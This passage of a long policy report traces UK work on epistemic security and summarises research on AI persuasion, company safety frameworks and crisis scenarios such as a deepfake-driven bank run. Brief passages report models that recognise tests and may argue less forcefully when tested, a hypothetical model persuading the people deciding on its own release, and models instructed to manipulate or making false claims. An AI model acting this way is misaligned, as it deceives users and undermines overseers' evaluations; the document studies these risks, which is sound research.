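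The Future Fund's figures only partly support the idea that funders wanted direct routes. The fund gave epistemic institutions four times as much as great power relations, although war between great powers is a risk factor too. Money for indirect work was available in 2022, but little of it seems to have gone to work on whether a whole society could act on what it knew, perhaps because nobody was offering to run a project on it.

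The evidence suggests that this shift happened in two stages. In 2021 and 2022, work on epistemic security lapsed because the small group doing it dispersed. In 2023, governments wanted to act on AI, and the available proposals focused on models because models can be tested and their developers can be regulated. Partisan arguments about truth also made epistemic security less attractive, especially in America. The evidence for this account is circumstantial, and private government records could change the conclusion.

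### Whether the work moved

On a more optimistic account, the work carried on under other names. The AI Safety Institute's launch materials included social harms such as misinformation in its remit. In May 2024 the government announced grants for "systemic AI safety", which meant protecting society from AI risks, such as deepfakes, as well as making models safer. CSER's *Shahar Avin leads new grant programme* reports that Avin would lead the programme on secondment to the institute, in partnership with the Turing and others. Avin, who probably named epistemic security, was therefore in charge of government money for something close to it, and the Turing had been one of his original partners.

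The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, also has staff who work on making society more resilient to frontier AI. The Blavatnik School of Government profiles one of them in *Rebecca Anselmetti*. Avin has since returned to Cambridge and is an assistant research professor at CSER, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's page *Shahar Avin*.

This is good evidence that people still cared about the problem and that different groups took up parts of it. The institute took on deepfakes, the developers' safety teams took on persuasion, and the online-safety regulators took on false posts. But the 2020 report had warned against this division, because a fix for one part can make another worse. For example, if a regulator got platforms to label AI-made videos and a developer made its chatbot less persuasive, both could report success while the public learned to distrust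 real videos that had no label and ignored the chatbot when it was right about an evacuation.

The work's place at the institute was also less secure than it appeared. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they said it would not focus on freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Nobody in the new arrangement was responsible for assessing whether the separate efforts, taken together, left the country able to respond to a crisis.

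## Persuasion as a capability to be tested, 2020–2026

AI developers can measure how much a conversation with one of their models changes people's minds. This helped keep persuasion in their safety policies when the rest of epistemic security dropped out. But the first people to write about persuasive AI as a catastrophic risk worried more broadly about its effects on whole societies.

### Persuasion tools and truthful machines

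In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, considered software that analyses an audience, chooses what people read, chats with them, or coaches a human persuader during a conversation. He expected these tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, so that people would become only somewhat worse at reasoning together. He still took this seriously, because a society worse at noticing problems in general would be worse at noticing problems with AI. He gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools were potentially a more important cause than AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

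Much of the danger Kokotajlo described could arise without a propagandist, because people might use the tools to strengthen their own beliefs, as in Clarke and Whittlestone's later example of churches and parties. His view that the tools would outpace the defences was partly a guess. He mentioned the suggestion that printing helped cause Europe's religious wars, but printing also spread the scientific work that settled many disputes.

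A year later Beth Barnes, who went on to found the AI testing organisation METR, tried to define how persuasive a system would have to be to cause concern. An AI would meet her higher bar if about half of the people who talked to it, after a warning that it might lie to them, still ended up trusting it more than their other sources for the next few days. An AI companion would meet her lower bar if, after some months, it affected the opinions of about half its users as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would.

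Barnes thought that people probably exaggerated the effects of propaganda on social media, which fits the later evidence. She thought persuasion was limited by people's time, and that a company could give every voter a charming artificial friend, though nobody could afford to provide human ones. She also explained why developers might build persuasive systems without meaning to. Asking people whether an answer convinced them is cheaper than paying an expert to check whether it was right, so companies that train models on human ratings may teach them to convince. Even so, she guessed that the threat was perhaps ten times smaller than that of more standard alignment failures.

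*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed setting standards for what AI systems may say. An AI that sells insurance, for instance, may learn to make whatever statements lead to sales, true or false, without anything like an intention to deceive. Laws against lying often depend on intention, so they are poorly suited to such a system.

Evans and colleagues distinguish a truthful system, which says only what is true, from an honest one, which says only what it believes. They prefer to require truthfulness because it can be judged without working out what a machine believes, and because an honesty rule could reward a system for coming to believe convenient falsehoods. Since no system can be right about everything, they would forbid only "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. A chatbot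 would violate this rule by saying that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, as GPT-3 sometimes did, but not by repeating a well-supported scientific finding that later research overturned.

Some institutions would certify systems before release, and others would rule on disputed statements afterwards. Evans and colleagues warned that political interests might capture these bodies and use them for censorship or propaganda. Their proposal restricts only machines, so it threatens free speech less than a law against false posts would. But it does little about statements that are true but misleading. For example, the accurate newspaper reports of rare deaths that discouraged Americans from getting vaccinated would have met the standard.

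### Persuasion on the list of dangerous capabilities

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) did the most to turn these worries into a testing programme. Kokotajlo, by then at OpenAI, was one of its 21 authors. The paper listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, acquiring weapons, and "persuasion and manipulation". A model has this last capability if it is good at shaping people's beliefs, even false ones, and can get people to do things they otherwise wouldn't, including unethical acts. Google DeepMind was already working on one test, a game in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

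Shevlane and colleagues counted "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse" among the harms that could make a risk extreme. But they left structural risks out of scope because these depend heavily on factors outside the model, so testing the model reveals less about them. Their programme could therefore be used to look for a model that might damage public debate by being very persuasive, but it was not designed to find damage from many ordinary models, each harmless when tested alone. They acknowledged this kind of gap and warned that society might be less resilient to powerful AI than people expected.

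### How a persuasion test works

Researchers first ask participants to rate their agreement with a statement, such as that the government should build more nuclear power stations, from 0 to 100. They then divide the participants at random into two groups. The treatment group talks to a model instructed to argue for the statement, while the control group has no conversation or talks to an AI about something neutral. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the difference between the groups' average ratings is the model's effect.

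Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and the treatment group finishes at 61 and the control group at 52. The control group moved 2 points without any persuasion, perhaps because the question made people think, so the effect is 9 points rather than 11. This is an average shift, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people may have moved a long way.

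The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. If its members read a page of one-sided arguments instead of chatting about their hobbies, the test measures how much more persuasive conversation is than reading, and the effect will usually look smaller. This makes results from different experiments hard to compare.

### Persuading people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

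Some of the earliest strong results were encouraging. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three exchanges. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. Many psychologists had thought that conspiracy theories meet emotional needs that evidence can't address, but patient, detailed arguments against each theory worked quite well.

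In 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that a chatbot instructed to promote conspiracy theories could also talk people into them. The earlier result therefore doesn't show that AI persuasion favours the truth, and whether it does good or harm depends on who writes the instructions.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest set of tests is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration that included the UK's AI Security Institute. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

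Personal targeting, which had worried people since Cambridge Analytica, made little difference. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point. Model size mattered more, and Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points. Later training mattered even more. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size but trained differently by OpenAI, differed by 3.5 points.

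The researchers also told models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling models to provide lots of facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Across the experiments, models that made more checkable claims tended to change more minds.

Many of those claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of them using an AI model with web search, and on a sample of claims its ratings were similar to those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by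 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

Lying does not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. If so, a developer could make a persuasive chatbot more accurate without making it much less persuasive, and a rule against negligent falsehoods would place little burden on honest users.

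These results concern issues, on which many people have weak opinions. Opinions of candidates are harder to change. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

### AI against champion debaters

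None of this showed whether AI was more persuasive than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, as well as professional canvassers and members of the public. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. Listeners did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed their views, compared with a neutral chat.

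| Persuader | Average effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. This narrowed the gap, but the improvement was small enough to be chance. The debaters needed about a minute and a half to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI produced nearly 300 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can say in the time, as one would expect from the 2025 experiments.

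Listeners were poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were false, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

AI also persuaded people to give more money to charity. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

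Hackenburg and colleagues contacted all the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered the political questions, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect, as had the effects of both the AI and the humans on donations. A lasting shift of two points could still decide a close election if the persuasion reached most voters. But the researchers had paid people for their attention, for a median of 14 minutes, and a campaign would struggle to get that much from someone who dislikes politics. The 2026 paper suggests that the number of people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is.

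### Separating manipulation from persuasion

Convincing someone with good evidence is legitimate, so a safety test should ideally distinguish it from manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The Google DeepMind study tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, or read one-sided cards on the same subject.

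The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as getting people to choose the riskier of two funds. In one version they told it to use manipulative techniques, and in the other not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative technique in the first version and 8.8% in the second. But the model was usually no better at changing minds when it manipulated more often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, perhaps because people noticed them.

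Results also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions sometimes did worse than the cards. Participants in India usually responded differently from those in Britain and America. A company that tests its model only on Americans, and only on politics, may therefore learn little about how it would affect patients in India.

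Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight techniques, including false promises, false urgency and turning people against an out-group. An invented statistic doesn't clearly belong to any of the eight, although misrepresenting facts fits their definition of manipulation. Much of AI's persuasive power seems to come from the number of claims it makes, so a test of this kind also needs to check whether those claims are true.

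### What companies and the EU did about it

OpenAI was early to include persuasion in a formal safety policy, its Preparedness Framework of December 2023. The framework tracked four risks: persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. OpenAI would rate each model from low to critical in every category, and would not release one that still rated high after safeguards. In August 2024 persuasion was the only category in which it rated GPT-4o above low. That December it rated o1 medium for persuasion, reporting that o1 argued better than most people but showed no clearly superhuman ability.

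In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories. The revised framework covered only severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI said persuasion did not meet the criteria. It added that many of the problems persuasion raised needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations.

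The point about society is reasonable, and resembles Shevlane and colleagues' reason for leaving out structural risks. But they kept persuasion on their list as something a developer could test. A tracked category can also stop a release, while a ban on political campaigning applies only once people are using the model, and only on the company's own service. The timing looks worse in hindsight because, a year later, Hackenburg and colleagues used models including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to show that AI could out-persuade experts. That is close to the result OpenAI had said it did not see in o1.

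Google DeepMind did the opposite, adding harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. That November it judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. The two companies disagreed mainly about whether persuasion could ever lead to harm on a large enough scale to belong in such a policy, and less about the evidence.

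Chinese researchers test for persuasion too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. Its tests include conversations in which a model tries to influence a person, and others in which one model plays an influencer and another plays a voter.

The European Union made the broadest commitment. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists four risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign it,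 while OpenAI signed and so agreed to assess a risk that it had removed from its own framework three months earlier.

The AI Act itself bans some manipulative systems, but only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. The code is more useful for prevention because developers who follow it look for the ability to manipulate before anyone gets hurt. It also goes further than California's SB 53, which doesn't treat deceiving the public as a catastrophic risk in itself. However, the code refers to large populations, while the available tests mostly measure individuals. Akbulut and colleagues say their one-to-one conversations only partly address manipulation of groups or society.

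### What a nine-minute conversation can't show

These tests usually examine one model with one goal, but the public will hear from many models with different goals. Suppose everyone in a country rates their support for a policy at 50 out of 100. Half of them then use a chatbot that argues for the policy, half use one that argues against it, and each chatbot moves its users by 10 points. The national average is still 50, but the country now has two camps 20 points apart. Each developer would find a 10-point effect when testing its own chatbot and would miss the division. If everyone used both chatbots, the effects might cancel out. Predicting which will happen requires knowing who uses which chatbots, and that can't be learned from testing a single model.

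The experiments also assume that people in the treatment group don't influence those in the control group. That assumption is reasonable for strangers on a survey website but not for neighbours. If a chatbot persuades a woman to refuse a vaccine, she may infect a man who has never used a chatbot. He may also read posts written by AI and live under a government elected partly by voters whom chatbots persuaded. Once most people use chatbots, it is hard to find a control group unaffected by them.

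Loss of trust can make a model look safer in persuasion tests. If people dismissed every fluent argument because a machine might have written it, all models would score low, but a health ministry's accurate warning might be dismissed for the same reason. A low score is therefore reassuring only if people can still recognise a good argument.

This complicates the use of warnings. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short general warning before people talked to a model meant to change their views. One of its experiments also told some participants what that model was meant to do. The warning gave some protection. The study also measured general trust in AI, which matters because a warning that made people ignore chatbots altogether would also lead them to ignore accurate corrections. A warning about a model's specific purpose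 seems less likely to have this effect, since it gives people a reason to doubt only that model.

Dependence takes longer to develop than most experiments last. Barnes was worried about a companion that someone talks to for months, whereas the test conversations took minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain an effect or increase it. Suppose that one conversation moves someone by 10 points and that 40% of any shift remains a month later, roughly as in the 2025 experiments. After a single conversation, 4 points remain after one month and 1.6 after two. But if the person has the same conversation every month, and the effects simply add up, the shift eventually reaches 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points, after each conversation and falls to about 7 before the next. Nobody has shown that the effects do add up. People might get bored, or reach a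 limit on how far their views will shift. Still, a company whose users return every day can't learn much about this by testing single conversations.

Dependence can also have effects other than a shift in opinion. Someone who asks a chatbot about everything may hold accurate beliefs and still be helpless when the network fails during a flood. A persuasion test would not detect this problem, because the chatbot's answers were not meant to change anyone's mind.

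The tests may also understate how persuasive models are. In the second international AI safety report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that recognised a persuasion test might argue less forcefully than it would with a real voter.

### Why test for it anyway

An incomplete test can still prevent some harm. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the newer of two versions of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive, while the share of its claims that were accurate was more than 12 points lower. A developer that ran this test before release could see the change and retrain the model without having to settle whether social media polarises people or how much trust a democracy needs.

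Persuasion also matters inside AI companies, where a model with harmful goals might try to persuade the people who decide whether it is safe to release. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this danger. Even someone who doubts that chatbots can swing elections has reason to take it seriously, because the model would need to persuade only a few people.

Regulators would do better to target false claims than persuasiveness. A limit on a model's persuasiveness would also restrict chatbots that talk people out of conspiracy theories or explain why a vaccine is safe. A limit on false claims, such as the one Evans and colleagues proposed in 2021, would not affect these uses. Enforcing such a limit was hard to imagine then because someone would have had to check an enormous number of statements, but Hackenburg and colleagues have since checked nearly half a million automatically. Someone would still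 have to decide what counts as false on disputed subjects, so the danger of political capture remains. A regulator could start with clear cases such as invented statistics and wrong voting deadlines.

Rules for the largest models would miss some persuasive smaller ones. In the 2025 experiments, researchers took a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop and added a second model, which chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This made the small model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Anyone with modest resources could do the same and ignore the safeguards. But a propagandist would still have to find people willing to talk to the model, while the big companies already have hundreds of millions of users, so it makes sense for rules to begin with the systems people use.

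The main danger in regulating only the measurable part of the risk is that officials may think they have dealt with all of it. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that people might put too much faith in test results, and persuasion tests are especially prone to this because a low score sounds like good news about society. OpenAI was probably right that many of these problems need a society-wide response. A developer can make its chatbot more accurate, but it can't decide who should correct a rumour during a bank run or make sure an evacuation order reaches people who no longer trust the news.

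## Epistemic security as crisis planning in the UK, 2024–2026

Seger brought the subject with her when she moved to Demos, which writes for ministers, regulators and broadcasters. They can't retrain a chatbot, but they can decide who speaks to the public in a crisis. The Southport riots in the summer of 2024 gave them a reason to pay attention. Over the next two years, Demos and CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's security centre, treated epistemic security as a branch of emergency planning, like preparing for floods.

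### The information supply chain

Demos's first long report on the subject, *Epistemic security 2029*, presumably takes its title from the deadline for Britain's next general election, August 2029. The report describes information as reaching people through a supply chain, as bread and petrol do. For example, an engineer measures a rising river, a press officer turns the reading into a warning, a local newspaper publishes it, and a resident moves her car. If the newspaper has closed, her car may be flooded even though the reading was accurate and she would have acted on the warning.

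The 2020 definition already covered the production, distribution, acquisition and assessment of information. The supply chain analogy adds the people and businesses who do this work, and draws attention to whether they can afford to continue. The analogy is less helpful for assessment, because food is just as nourishing whoever delivers it, while a resident may ignore a correct warning from a council she distrusts.

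Demos found four weak points in Britain's information supply: the move of most communication online, struggling news organisations, foreign influence and gaps in regulation. It recommended that the government carry out a new analysis of the threats, make clear who in government is responsible, update regulation, use media policy to support domestic sources of information that democracy needs, and protect elections. The election measures included a way to call out suspected foreign influence, better protection for candidates facing threats, and limits on political advertising.

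The first two recommendations resemble those of 2020, which were mostly for more analysis and expertise. The other three are closer to measures a minister could put in a bill. Support for news organisations was also new, and it moved the programme further from AI, since local newspapers were losing advertising to websites long before chatbots existed.

Demos also launched the Epistemic Security Network in 2025. Hannah Perry led the launch, and the network is a policy platform for people and organisations that want to strengthen these supply chains, according to her Tech Policy Press profile. The network has no official powers, but it has given the subject a permanent home, which the Cambridge project never had.

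In November 2026 the network held a launch event for Demos' *Fill the Void* (2026), which examines disputes over housing for asylum seekers in Epping Forest, Greater Manchester and Dudley. The study draws on 15 focus groups with 131 residents and about half a million online posts. Residents had lost trust in the media and elected representatives as sources of local news. Local influencers had become community spokespeople, and the administrators of Facebook groups had become powerful gatekeepers. This is a practical problem for emergency planners, because the person best placed to correct a rumour may be a volunteer who runs a Facebook group and whose phone number no official has. The study covers only three places, all with heated disputes, so it can't represent the whole country.

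### Four imagined crises

In September 2025 Demos and CETaS brought together 30 experts from industry, universities and government to invent and analyse four crises. The report, *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, came out in January 2026. Seger, Sam Stockwell of CETaS, Perry and three others wrote it, according to distillations/constellations.

One of the crises is a run on Britain's banks. In another, far-right terrorists carry out a chemical attack, and deepfakes and coordinated disinformation blame a minority community, which leads to revenge attacks. In a third, the courts stop working properly because AI has corrupted digital records and nobody can verify the evidence. In the fourth, a foreign technology superpower uses its control of digital infrastructure to cripple essential services and extract political concessions.

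The participants mapped each crisis and then added possible interventions, as in 2020. Seven areas for action came up in all four scenarios, as Seger explains:

- reviving local and regional news
- teaching people to judge media and information
- showing where content came from, for example with digital signatures and watermarks
- cybersecurity and digital infrastructure
- managing the risks of AI systems that distort knowledge on a large scale
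- agreeing in advance what online platforms will do in a crisis
- updating the government's emergency plans to cover failures of information as well as physical damage

Seger says these seven areas give governments a place to start, but she also calls each one a massive undertaking and doesn't say which should come first. A minister with money for only one would have to choose between, say, local newspapers and the banks' computers without an estimate of what either would achieve. The report's abstract describes the seven as promising to be "the most efficient targets". Workshop participants could identify interventions that affect many parts of a map, but they could only guess at the costs and effects that determine efficiency.

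### The bank run, link by link

Seger describes the bank-run scenario more fully than the others. It begins with hostile states gradually damaging confidence in British banks and ends with the national financial system heading for collapse. The table separates the events that have happened before from the connections the scenario assumes. This report adds the precedents from Tesco Bank and Northern Rock to those Seger gives.

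| Step | Precedent | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile states spread exaggerated but plausible stories about British banks | Foreign information operations against Britain are persistent | The stories noticeably reduce trust in banks |
| Thieves take small sums from accounts, and propagandists claim the banks are hiding it | In 2016 thieves took about £2.3 million from Tesco Bank customers | Many people believe in a cover-up |
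| Panic spreads through social media, private messages and deepfakes of trusted financial figures | The Metro Bank rumour spread on WhatsApp, and a deepfake of the consumer champion Martin Lewis led someone to put £76,000 into a fake fund | A deepfake makes large numbers of people withdraw money |
| Banking apps fail as customers rush to move their savings | Northern Rock's website failed during the run of 2007 | Several large banks fail in this way at once |
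| One bank needs emergency support, and people take this as proof of collapse | News of emergency support set off the run on Northern Rock | The panic spreads to the whole system |

Every step has some precedent, but no single case contains the whole sequence, and the links between steps are the least certain part. Tesco Bank refunded its customers and kept operating. The Martin Lewis deepfake persuaded someone to hand over money in the hope of profit, which doesn't show that a similar fake could frighten a million people into emptying their accounts.

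Metro Bank's customers also had more to go on than an invented story. In January 2019 the bank admitted that it had misclassified some of its loans, and its share price fell sharply. It was about to raise £375 million from investors when the WhatsApp messages spread that May. Customers were wrong to think that the bank was about to fail, and it survived.

The run on Northern Rock is the better guide to how the scenario would end. In September 2007 the BBC correctly reported that the bank had asked the Bank of England for emergency funding, so there was no false claim for fact-checkers to correct. Customers queued outside branches the next morning, and the run stopped a few days later, after the government guaranteed their deposits.

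Deposit protection has become more generous since then, and in December 2025 the limit rose to £120,000 per person per bank. Most savers would now lose little if a rumour about their bank proved true. But a guarantee doesn't help someone whose banking app stops working on the day she needs to buy food, and several failed apps would look much like a collapse. Cybersecurity and reliable infrastructure therefore seem the most valuable of the seven areas for this crisis, since they would work whatever people believed.

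Seger adds that only 43% of Britons consider the government trustworthy and that the cost of living has left many people anxious. Both would make official reassurance less effective. She argues that the run hasn't happened because the right factors haven't yet coincided. It could equally be because one of the conjectures in the table is false, and the workshop had no way to tell these explanations apart.

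### What changed after 2020

The method hardly changed between the two reports. Both used invented crises, systems maps and red-teaming, and both warned against isolated fixes before recommending action in seven areas. Two of the earlier scenarios have obvious successors in the later report. The economic collapse scenario became the bank run, and the scenario of xenophobic ethnic cleansing became a smaller and more plausible one about violence after a chemical attack.

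AI has a much larger role than in 2020. None of the 2020 recommendations mentioned it by name, but the seven areas now include managing its risks and tools for showing where content came from. AI-generated fakes appear in the bank run and chemical attack scenarios, and AI causes the breakdown of the courts. The fourth scenario, dependence on foreign technology companies, had no equivalent among the six crises of 2020. A small real example from outside Britain came in May 2025, when the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague lost access to his Microsoft email account after American sanctions, although Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court.

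The new areas do not include the fines for careless publishers and certificates for responsible ones that CSER suggested in 2020. Supporting local news and marking a video's origin require officials to make fewer decisions about who is telling the truth. This seems wise, given how people reacted to government disinformation units during the pandemic, but it also leaves less to deter someone who knowingly starts a rumour.

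### Did the earlier scenarios come true?

Seger claims that the earlier work anticipated COVID-19 and the Southport riots, but this covers only two of the six older scenarios. The first workshops took place in 2018, so enough time has passed to check all six against events.

The global health crisis scenario is the clear predictive success. The rumours and the strain on health services that the participants imagined arrived within two years, though almost any modern pandemic would have brought them. It would have been far more impressive to predict that people would set fire to phone masts, as they did across Britain in April 2020 because of a rumour that 5G caused Covid-19.

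The xenophobic violence scenario was at best a partly correct prediction. Rioters in 2024 attacked mosques and hotels that housed asylum seekers, and false claims about the killer helped to bring them out. The attacks were terrible, but they were not ethnic cleansing. The scenario also had a recent precedent, because Myanmar's army had driven hundreds of thousands of Rohingya people out of the country in 2017, after years of hate speech on Facebook.

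Fake news campaigns by states and character assassinations were already common in 2018, so later examples can't count as successful predictions. Britain has not had an economic collapse caused by bad information, nor has it reached epistemic babble, in which people lose all ability to separate truth from fiction. In a YouGov poll for Full Fact in March 2026, only 3% of British adults found it very easy to tell whether a video was genuine, but people still distinguished between sources. Government department websites were the only institution in the poll that more people trusted than distrusted for accurate information, while 88% distrusted social media platforms. People who had lost all ability to tell what was true would have no basis for trusting some sources more than others.

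One scenario clearly came true, one partly did, two described existing problems and two haven't happened. This is a respectable result for planners, who want to be ready for plausible events whether or not they occur, but it is weak evidence that the method can predict events. A better test would specify in advance what counts as a correct prediction, such as a rumour that causes £1 billion of withdrawals from a solvent British bank before 2030, and ask both workshop participants and outsiders to estimate its probability.

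The pattern seen in Southport recurred in Belfast in June 2026. After Stephen Ogilvie was stabbed there, people shared footage of the attack and false images of the victim. Crest Advisory, a consultancy on crime and policing, reports an association between this material and disorder in the city.

### AI in real emergencies

In February 2026 CETaS followed the invented crises with a study of real ones. Its researchers interviewed 25 experts, reviewed earlier work and ran a simulation of an AI-driven security incident. Horton (2026) reports in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* that they found at least 15 major crises around the world since July 2024 in which AI had added to the confusion.

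People used AI in different ways in these cases. *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) describes AI-made songs after the Southport murders that called on people to "hunt down" groups they associated with the killer. After the Bondi Beach terrorist attack in Australia in December 2025, a pro-Kremlin network shared a fake image that appeared to show a survivor staging his injuries, and it received more than 10 million views. Neither the songs nor the image needed to fool an expert, and a song can encourage violence without making a factual claim.

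Other cases involved mistakes. After the American activist Charlie Kirk was shot in 2025, the FBI released blurred pictures of a suspect, and amateur detectives used AI to sharpen them. The software can't recover detail the camera never recorded, so it added false detail, and many versions changed the man's face or shirt. The chatbot Grok named an innocent person as the killer. During that year's fighting between India and Pakistan, Grok also misidentified old footage from an airport in Sudan as an Indian missile strike on a Pakistani airbase.

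According to Stockwell, chatbots have little information about events that began after their training, so they search the web. In the first hours of a crisis, the web contains mostly guesses, which the chatbot repeats in a confident tone. Chatbots may therefore be least reliable when people most need an answer. CETaS wants AI companies to show prominent warnings when users ask about unfolding events.

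The count of 15 shows that AI now appears regularly in crises, but it doesn't show that AI made each one worse. For example, Stockwell traces the false name of the Southport attacker to Channel3Now, a website that seems to have used AI to repackage trending stories for money, with little human editing. But other reports found the name on X before the site published it. A person could have invented the name without AI, and the riots could still have happened.

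A car attack in Liverpool in May 2025 suggests that a quick police announcement can help prevent riots. A driver hit dozens of people at a football victory parade, and speculation that he was an immigrant began at once. According to Stockwell, 40% of it came from inauthentic accounts, apparently run to earn money from engagement. Merseyside Police, who had also dealt with Southport, announced within hours that they had arrested a white British man, and no riots followed. This is only one comparison, and the truth happened to contradict the rumour. If the driver had been an asylum seeker, a quick announcement might have had a very different effect.

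CETaS wants the government to monitor such incidents against agreed indicators, set severity thresholds that trigger a response, and arrange in advance to exchange data with AI companies. It also asks the media regulator Ofcom to examine how people make money from AI-enabled disinformation. This approach could cover the Liverpool accounts without anyone having to judge what they said. Stockwell also sees uses for AI in countering disinformation, such as software that found where in Britain false stories about Southport were concentrated.

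### From catastrophe to democracy

The programme's case now rests mainly on democracy and resilience. The abstract of the January 2026 report still mentions pandemics and climate change, and the report's central idea, that societies need reliable information to coordinate in a crisis, comes directly from the Cambridge work. But the report contains no argument about extinction or global catastrophe. None of the four scenarios threatens humanity, and they no longer include a pandemic, the most dangerous crisis in the 2020 set.

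The change is clearest in *Verification, deliberation, accountability*, a guest report that Demos published in October 2025. Higgins and Martin (2025) argue that democracy needs people to be able to find out what is true, see that their voices matter, and hold power to account. Eliot Higgins founded Bellingcat, which investigates wars and crimes using public evidence, and Natalie Martin is an academic. CAMD's *Demos reports on framework for tackling* introduces them and their framework.

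Each of the three functions can be substantial, performative or simulated. Suppose a hospital has covered up a series of deaths. Accountability is substantial if an inquiry finds out why and managers lose their jobs. It is performative if the inquiry takes place but nothing changes, and simulated if the inquiry exists to protect the managers. Higgins and Martin think that crises, bad actors and the incentives of digital platforms push democracies from substantial functions towards simulated ones.

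The framework is useful because it explains why people may have good reasons to distrust official information, such as having watched several empty inquiries. A focus on hostile propaganda can obscure this possibility. But Higgins and Martin also require that people can see the three functions working and trust them. An honest inquiry would therefore fail the test if a smear campaign persuaded people that it was corrupt, and that problem needs a quite different remedy from a dishonest inquiry.

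In August 2026, Demos revisited its recommendations. Perry, Moores and Devine (2026) concluded that Britain's information environment had become more vulnerable in the 18 months since *Epistemic security 2029*. They described a "democratic emergency" and asked the next government to coordinate departments, confront unaccountable corporate power, reduce dependence on foreign technology and revive trusted news.

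In a 2023 paper, Seger had asked people who work on global catastrophes to make epistemic security a priority. Arguing from democracy is easier in one respect, because it doesn't require showing how a rumour could lead to the end of civilisation. Southport is enough to show that bad information can do serious harm. But epistemic security now competes with every other democratic reform, and nobody in the programme has special responsibility for the worst emergencies. A measure that works well after a stabbing, such as a prompt police statement, may achieve little in a two-year pandemic.

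### The Turing's turn to defence

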